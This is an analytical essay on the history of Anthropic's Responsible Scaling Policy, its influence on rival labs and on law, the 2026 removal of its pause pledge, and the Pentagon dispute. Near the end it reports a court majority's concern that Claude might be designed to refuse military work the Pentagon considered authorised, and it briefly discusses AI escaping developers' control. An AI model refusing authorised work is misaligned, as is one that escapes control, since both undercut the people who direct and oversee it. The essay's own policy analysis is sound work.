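Anthropic did not invent the responsible scaling policy. Amodei told the summit that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, had suggested it. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) credited the centre's evaluation team, ARC Evals, with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its own. ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous capabilities, became a separate organisation called METR in December 2023.

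A week after Anthropic published its policy, the evaluators at METR published a general version, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR asks developers to state which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections they need, how they will test, whether they would pause, and how outsiders can check. METR was consulting several parties and hoped more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. It would probably have pressed the idea on OpenAI and Google DeepMind even if Anthropic had declined to go first.

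METR's influence was not entirely independent of Anthropic's, though. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

Politicians were interested too. METR pointed to a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and a press release that California state senator Scott Wiener issued on 13 September, six days before Anthropic published the RSP. That same month Donelan asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas her request covered. The first was "responsible capability scaling", under which companies would say in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and at what level of danger they would slow down or pause.

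Seven companies had replied by 27 October, and two of the replies suggest that Anthropic's rivals were already moving in this direction. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI announced a new team and a planned "Risk-Informed Development Policy". Google DeepMind (2023) was exploring a range of risk categories with recommended safeguards for each. These replies came less than six weeks after the RSP, which is little time for a large company to start from nothing. Researchers from both companies had also co-written *Frontier AI regulation* with Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, which proposed that developers assess a model's risks and use the results to inform decisions about its release.

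### Did rivals follow Anthropic or their governments?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the RSP |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes its general proposal |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign commitments at the Seoul summit |
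| 3 February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI publishes a draft as the Paris summit opens |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |

Assessing the RSP in its third year, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of it. That is fair for OpenAI, which took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight and planned to have its framework working only by early 2025.

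Google DeepMind's timing fits the diplomatic calendar better. It published its safety framework four days before the Seoul summit, and Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reports that it issued an updated version the week before the Paris summit. At Seoul, companies including Meta and xAI promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. They also promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Meta and xAI published their frameworks within a week of the deadline. Both could have copied Anthropic for well over a year before that but had not, so the governments' deadline better explains when they acted.

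Anthropic may still have influenced what the governments asked for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies when the sixteen companies signed. Officials could ask the other companies for something three leading labs had shown to be possible. Without those examples, the companies might have signed something vaguer. Anthropic's best claim to have affected Meta and xAI rests on this indirect influence, but it shares the credit with METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

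OpenAI's framework is the most likely case of direct imitation, because no summit was near. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) recognised other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies". It linked to the proposal by ARC Evals (now METR) and not to Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic was then the only company with a policy of that name. The framework also defined catastrophic risk partly as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a figure that appears in Anthropic's policy but not in METR's proposal. OpenAI had probably read Anthropic's policy closely. But it had announced its plan in October, and its board had fired and reinstated Altman in November, so by December the company had its own reasons to look careful.

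Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, in that order, and thanks METR for its expertise. Credits like these are weak evidence of influence, since companies like to please governments. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents the company's framework as progress on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments, although OpenAI had published the framework five months before the Seoul summit.

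### What the frameworks share

The first three frameworks have the same basic design. Each company names dangerous capabilities, tests for them at intervals, and links security measures and release limits to the results.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological weapons | The model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse | Someone with basic training could create a threat, or an expert a new kind of threat | The model significantly helps a non-expert develop a known threat, or an expert a new one |
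| Other dangers | Autonomous replication | Cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy | Cyberattacks, autonomy, automated AI research |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No release if the remaining risk is above "medium", no further development if it is above "high" | Put development or release on hold, or adopt other measures such as more precise tests |
| Growth in effective compute between tests | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times |

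Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. All three companies used it to schedule their tests but chose different intervals. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. Longer gaps between tests save work but make it more likely that a capability will appear unnoticed.

Google DeepMind's first version was also incomplete. It described four levels of extra security and three of extra deployment safeguards, but deferred deciding which capabilities would require which level. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized it as less specific and less firm than other labs' policies. Karnofsky (2024) defended such rough drafts in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, arguing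 that mature risk management could take decades, so companies should publish early versions and keep improving them. On that view, a framework should be judged by whether later versions get stronger.

The frameworks that followed Seoul differ more. Meta based its thresholds on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. On a natural reading, a model would not meet the threshold if a competitor's model already gave the same help, a comparison Anthropic had ruled out in its footnote. xAI relied heavily on scores in public tests. Its August 2025 version, for example, accepted a model that lied less than half the time on a standard test of honesty. Both companies kept the promise to publish a framework, but neither framework was as strict as the original.

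Provisions that let a lab relax its own rules also spread. METR had suggested in 2023 that a developer might keep scaling if less careful rivals made stopping pointless, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another company passed a threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted a similar provision in April 2025, promising to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. These provisions address a real problem, since one lab's pause may achieve little if others carry on, but they also let the least careful company trigger a change in everyone's standards.

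### Filters for biological weapons

Changes to rivals' products are better evidence of Anthropic's influence than changes to their policy documents. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical or biological weapons. It published the method in early 2025 and switched on its ASL-3 safeguards that May. Anthropic writes that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers, but it doesn't name them.

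OpenAI is clearly one of them. It put a monitor for biological and chemical requests on its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3. In July it added a two-stage monitor to ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as highly capable in biology. xAI reported filters for biological and chemical weapons on Grok 4 that summer. Google said in August that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for help with such weapons and that the company was adding safeguards. Meta at that time let anyone download the weights of its main models, so it could not have forced users to keep a filter in place.

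Anthropic published its research before OpenAI built its monitor, so OpenAI may have learned from it. But several companies' models were reaching the same level of biological knowledge in the same few months, and each company's framework required it to respond. This could explain most of the pattern even if no company copied another.

The filters nevertheless count against Adler's view that competition improves only the safety that customers notice. Hardly any customer wants a filter for biological weapons, and many biologists dislike having legitimate questions blocked, but labs adopted the filters anyway. If the frameworks led them to do so, the spread of the frameworks made some difference to how much the models would help a terrorist.

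### How far apart the companies remain

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, asks independent experts to grade the companies for its AI Safety Index. These are the overall grades from two editions a year apart:

| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
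| xAI | D− | D |
| Meta | F | D |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind came closer to Anthropic over the year, as expected in a race to the top. xAI and Meta improved too but stayed well behind, even though both had published frameworks between the two editions. The institute changed its indicators and some of its graders, so small changes in scores mean little. The index also rewards disclosure, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does. In the 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans, the danger that Anthropic's founders worried about most.

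SaferAI, a French nonprofit, looked more narrowly at risk management in July 2025. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than weak. Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind here, so the order below the top two depends on what the graders measure. Both organisations ranked Anthropic first, but neither thought Anthropic's standard was high enough.

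### From voluntary policy to law

Anthropic says the principles behind these voluntary frameworks helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. The resemblance is clear. Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers that build very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards, follow it, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor agreed to a version of the RAISE Act that is close to California's law but has a 72-hour reporting deadline. It takes effect in January 2027.

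Under the EU's code, developers of the most capable models commit to a similar framework. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

California's law requires companies to have a safety framework like Anthropic's but omits the most demanding parts of Anthropic's policy. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and doesn't require anyone to pause. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. The law does bind companies to what they have written, with penalties that the Seoul commitments lacked. This may also make companies more careful about making ambitious promises.

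Anthropic acknowledges that its policy did not work as it had hoped. It had expected to use the evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other labs and governments to act together, but the test results were unclear. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took until after more powerful models were available. Anthropic concluded that such uncertain evidence made a weak case for industry-wide action, and that the American government had moved slowly on safety.

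### Anthropic's part in the California bills

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to write a safety protocol, follow it and be able to shut their models down. The state's attorney general could have sued a company for unsafe practices before any harm occurred.

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes after they happened rather than enforce safety rules in advance, and it opposed creating a new agency. Wiener accepted several of its requests. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed it in September.

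Critics among AI safety researchers think Anthropic used its reputation for caution to remove the parts of the bill that could have prevented a disaster. They see the same pattern in June 2025, when Amodei argued in The New York Times against a ten-year ban on state AI laws but wanted those laws to focus narrowly on transparency. That month Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, complained that the RAISE Act was too broad and could hurt small companies. Bores answered that the act's spending threshold already exempted them.

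Anthropic's defenders reply that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed safety rules, and that the amendments gave SB 1047 a better chance of becoming law. Because Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's concessions were worth making. Anthropic's lukewarm support was still more than OpenAI, Google or Meta offered.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency rules. Wiener revised SB 53 along those lines. On 8 September, five days before the legislature passed the bill, Anthropic became the first major lab to endorse it. The endorsement may have helped persuade Newsom, who had heard the industry call SB 1047 unworkable, but it came too late to shape most of the bill.

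Critics on the other side think Anthropic has too much influence. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of damaging start-ups. Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which answers most of the complaint about start-ups. The safety critics' charge is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic supported laws that made its rivals publish what it already published and resisted giving the state power to act before any harm had occurred.

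### The four questions

Anthropic made modest sacrifices for the RSP. Amodei spent 10–20% of his time on it for three months and another founder spent half, which comes to about two months of senior work. The classifiers were a larger sacrifice. Anthropic's researchers reported that an early version added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, though the company describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. A pause in training under the pledge could have been by far the largest sacrifice, but Anthropic never announced one.

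OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all changed their documents, and all but Meta also changed their products. If Anthropic had published nothing, METR would still have had its proposal and the British government would still have held a summit. OpenAI would probably still have produced a framework, perhaps some months later and with a weaker promise to stop. Anthropic's most distinctive contribution was to show that a company could make such a promise and keep competing. Its rivals copied the document more readily than the promise, and neither California nor New York required companies to make that promise.

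Anthropic both strengthened and weakened its own standard. It built the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised, and it credits the policy with forcing it to do so. But it had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and nine months after activating ASL-3 it described the higher levels as largely undefined. SaferAI had already lowered Anthropic's rating in October 2024 because a revised RSP was vaguer than the original. In February 2026, when laws based on the RSP's form were in place on both American coasts, Anthropic removed the pause pledge from the RSP.

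## Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government that autumn, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the pause commitment was perhaps the policy's most notable feature. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before 3.0, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such commitment.

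Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge is the strongest evidence that competition can lower a careful lab's standards, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. But from the start, Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen the pledge's restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it broadened this exception to cover careless rivals in general.

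### When Anthropic would now delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping the ASL-3 safeguards it already has. The more demanding measures, such as protecting model weights against theft by a state, are now recommendations for the industry. In May 2025 Anthropic had promised at least that much protection for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. It now says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally.

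Appendix A of the new policy contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. The two that involve a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
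| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good overall as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

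Anthropic therefore does not promise to delay when it is level with its competitors and one of them is careless. If Anthropic has already begun a delay, a careless competitor can end it by catching up.

The old and new policies also treat uncertainty differently. Under the May 2025 version, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Under Appendix A of the new policy, Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors. It admits that it will often lack such evidence, and in those cases it is free to continue.

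Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still choose to pause, and it wrote in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He regards the promises about competitors as a signal of intentions, not a serious solution to the coordination problem, because a lab can't easily find out what safeguards its rivals have.

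### The company's reasons

Anthropic had already found its tests of biological knowledge ambiguous, and its tests of AI research ability were becoming ambiguous too. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the company can't measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, that threshold is a poor basis for a decision as serious as a pause.

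Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help by the time its models needed the strictest safeguards. But it wrote that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had gained little traction with the federal government. Karnofsky shares the disappointment but says it was not new by 2026 and did not prompt the rewrite. He mainly wanted to correct flaws in the design of Anthropic's policy.

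Another reason was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need protection from state-backed attackers within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

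The RAND example slightly overstates the problem. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research centre, equate the old policy's next security standard with RAND's second-highest level. Anthropic had thought it might need stronger security than that but had not promised it. In May 2025 it also said the required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning, although it had not yet defined the strictest ones.

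Anthropic's central argument, though, is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, while careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist", he writes, and its rivals would probably find it easier to recruit and raise money. He also thinks a company that is winning is more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down.

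This prediction is plausible. In Gan's model, too, rivals sometimes respond to one lab's restraint by speeding up. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it withdrew the pledge.

The argument also applies at almost any level of danger, because no matter how risky Anthropic's next model is, a less careful rival may be close behind with a similar one. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that once a company decides that its presence improves the race, it can never decide not to race. Karnofsky, however, can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, and has written some down privately. But he doubts that he could define them well enough in advance to justify a commitment.

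### A reason not to declare a threshold crossed

The pledge also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model was dangerous. As Williams and Freund explain, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky, an insider, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments as a result. Because he has an interest in defending Anthropic, his admission of the pressure is more credible than his defense of the company's judgments.

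Anthropic could have addressed this problem by letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Instead it kept that decision for itself and removed most of the consequences of declaring that a model had crossed one. Anthropic is now more likely to be honest about a model's dangers, but admitting them obliges it to do less.

### Who relied on the pledge

A pledge to pause matters most when pausing is hard, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as that time came closer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, made this objection in an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that people need to be able to rely on commitments in unfavourable conditions, and said Anthropic and its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics, recruit researchers worried about safety, and promote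 voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded part of this. He thought the pledge had played some role in recruitment. He also said that he and other employees had made it seem much firmer than it was, which he called poor judgement. He disagreed about regulation, because he thought a working example at one company made lawmakers more likely to require the same of others.

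Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented there on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses tied to the mast. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had once rebuked a critic for saying the conditions for a pause were unclear. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. Karnofsky replied to the critics that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of people making important plans because of the pledge. Thomas's concession about recruitment suggests that some people did.

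The timing makes the reliance objection stronger. Thomas says that in January 2025 many employees could see early discussion of a similar change, and Karnofsky began pushing for this one in February. In May, Anthropic published a new version of the policy that still contained the commitment. This was not a false promise, because the company had not yet decided to drop the pledge. But its employees had reason to think it might, while an outsider deciding whether to join the company had no such reason.

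Dropping the pledge weakens Amodei's account of how recruitment raises standards. If candidates chose Anthropic partly for its pledge, the company benefited as soon as they joined and never had to pause. Its competitors may have learned that a demanding promise attracts good researchers and that a company can withdraw it before having to keep it.

Williams and Freund also object that other companies might now use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. They think that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for strong regulation. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the AI industry created the race it complains about by resisting laws that would have made its voluntary commitments binding.

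### Whether reports can replace the pledge

Several critics agree with Anthropic that the old policy was unworkable. Habryka thinks Anthropic should never have published the policy, given what the company was trying to do, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz prefers an open withdrawal to a quiet change just before a dangerous release. Williams and Freund also prefer dropping the pledge and explaining why. In their view, Anthropic would have lost its position if it had kept the pledge and paused. If it had kept the pledge and used the exception for careless rivals, it would have been tempted to understate how much danger its own models added.

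Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks, and in them the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic argues that its models add little risk because rivals' models are already dangerous, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of Anthropic's directors. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it, largely because of these reports. They knew of no other frontier lab that explained such decisions in a structured way.

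Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. Within six weeks it had met two of them, launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report, but completing the research will be more difficult.

Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, its safety policy officer, its board or the trust decides whether the public version does so. Reviewers cannot have a financial stake in the company, and they can publish their disagreements. Karnofsky admits that suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because many people in AI safety know Anthropic's staff socially or run nonprofits that might receive donations from them.

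Later changes to the policy both strengthened and weakened oversight of the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed its promise of unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, with the rest receiving a lightly redacted version. The wider access had been one of the checks on what the company left out of its public reports.

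Even an honest report may have less effect than a pause. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reports but told TIME that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Investors, customers and governments would notice if Anthropic stopped training, but they could easily overlook a long document in which the company called the risk high and explained why it was continuing.

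### How one defection can release every lab

Anthropic's rivals had already made some of their safeguards depend on what other companies did. In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended certain safeguards for the industry collectively, and warned that it might not adopt them itself unless others did something similar. Anthropic took much the same position a year later. Google DeepMind didn't specify what a rival would have to do for it to forgo the safeguards, or promise to announce that it was doing so.

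OpenAI's April 2025 provision for careless rivals is more demanding. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce any change and stay more protective than the rival.

A conditional promise can be dangerous. Suppose labs A, B and C each promise to use a costly safeguard unless a rival ships a comparable model without it. Each lab's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe with the safeguard and a 10% chance without it, and these risks are independent.

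| Labs using the safeguard | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5.9% |
| A and B | 13.6% |
| A | 20.6% |
| None | 27.1% |

C breaks its promise and ships without the safeguard. That releases A and B from their promises, and if both drop the safeguard too, the risk rises to 27.1%. C's defection directly adds about 8 percentage points, and the responses of A and B add nearly 14 more, although neither has broken its word. C is now released as well, because its rivals are shipping without the safeguard. C can't reverse this alone by restoring the safeguard, because A can still point to B and B can still point to A.

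The usual defence of such promises is that once C has dropped the safeguard, A adds little danger by doing the same. But in this example A would add 7 points, almost as much as C did. The defence works better for misuse, because blocking a terrorist's request on A's model protects few people if C's model will already help. It works badly for AI systems that escape their developers' control, because each lab then creates a separate danger. If OpenAI applied its condition about overall risk honestly, A could drop a safeguard against misuse but not one against loss of control.

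Appendix A has the same weakness as the promises in the example. Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only if it has strong evidence that all of its competitors are careful, so one careless lab is enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

### Investment from the Gulf

Seven months before the new policy, Amodei had defended lowering a different standard. Anthropic had reportedly refused Saudi investment in 2024 on national security grounds, but in July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it, but he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

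Amodei estimated that the Gulf had at least $100 billion to invest, and thought that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He still opposed building large AI training centres there, because he feared that authoritarian governments would gain control over powerful AI. Anthropic had argued for keeping such centres out of the region, but its competitors were going ahead with them. He thought this put Anthropic at a disadvantage, which it could partly offset by accepting purely financial investment. He recognised that Anthropic's hope of getting more money later might give the investors some soft power over it, and proposed refusing if they asked for anything beyond a financial investment. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September.

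Anthropic defended the two decisions differently. It said it dropped the pause pledge because pausing alone might make the world less safe. Amodei defended taking Gulf money as a moral compromise that would bring in capital to keep Anthropic competitive. He did not claim that taking it would in itself make the world safer, or that refusing it would directly do harm. His argument is easier to extend to other decisions, because almost any profitable compromise helps a company stay at the frontier. In both cases, though, Anthropic relaxed its own rule after failing to get one that applied to everyone.

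### The four questions

The pledge never led to an announced pause, so withdrawing it mainly hurt Anthropic's credibility. The company may now find it harder to persuade competitors or governments that its next promise will last.

Nobody has shown that a rival lowered its standards because of version 3.0. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted their conditional provisions about a year earlier. Anthropic's broader exception of October 2024 predated both, so Anthropic may have helped spread the loophole as well as the framework. But METR had suggested such an exception first, and all three companies knew its work.

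Competition explains why Anthropic removed its promise to stop instead of repairing it, and why its remaining promises to delay depend on what other companies do. Ambiguous tests and distorted incentives also contributed to the change, and would have been problems even for a lab with no rivals. But such a lab could have chosen clearer thresholds, or let outsiders judge them, and kept its promise.

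Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about more dangerous models. Its conduct has not weakened as much. Later in 2026, it withheld Mythos from general release and paused some of its training, even though the old pledge was no longer in force.

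## The Pentagon dispute of February 2026

Anthropic's new RSP, which no longer included the pause pledge, took effect on 24 February 2026. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday evening to remove its last two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused and lost the military work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

### What Anthropic permitted and what it refused

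American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while those limits were in force.

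In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objects to mass domestic surveillance on principle and doesn't trust existing law to prevent it. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objects to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, because he considers today's AI too unreliable. He thinks such weapons may eventually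 prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help the department improve them.

Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. According to Lin's order, the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the department did with Claude. Claude's training could still lead it to refuse some requests, which later mattered in court.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

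At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated Claude as essential to it.

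The department denied wanting to do what Anthropic refused to permit. According to DW, department spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore largely about wording. In Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the department's latest offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

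Zvi Mowshowitz gives more detail in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, though he sympathises with Anthropic and relies partly on private sources. In one dispute over wording, the department offered to keep the ability to override an AI system "as appropriate", but Anthropic's lawyers thought this would let the department decide that no override was appropriate. Mowshowitz thinks the two sides had probably found acceptable language on weapons. He says the department was willing to compromise elsewhere but insisted on using Claude to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans.

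On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

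### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and she found no reasonable basis to believe Anthropic would. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

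On 25 September, in a case under a broader law, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but held that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

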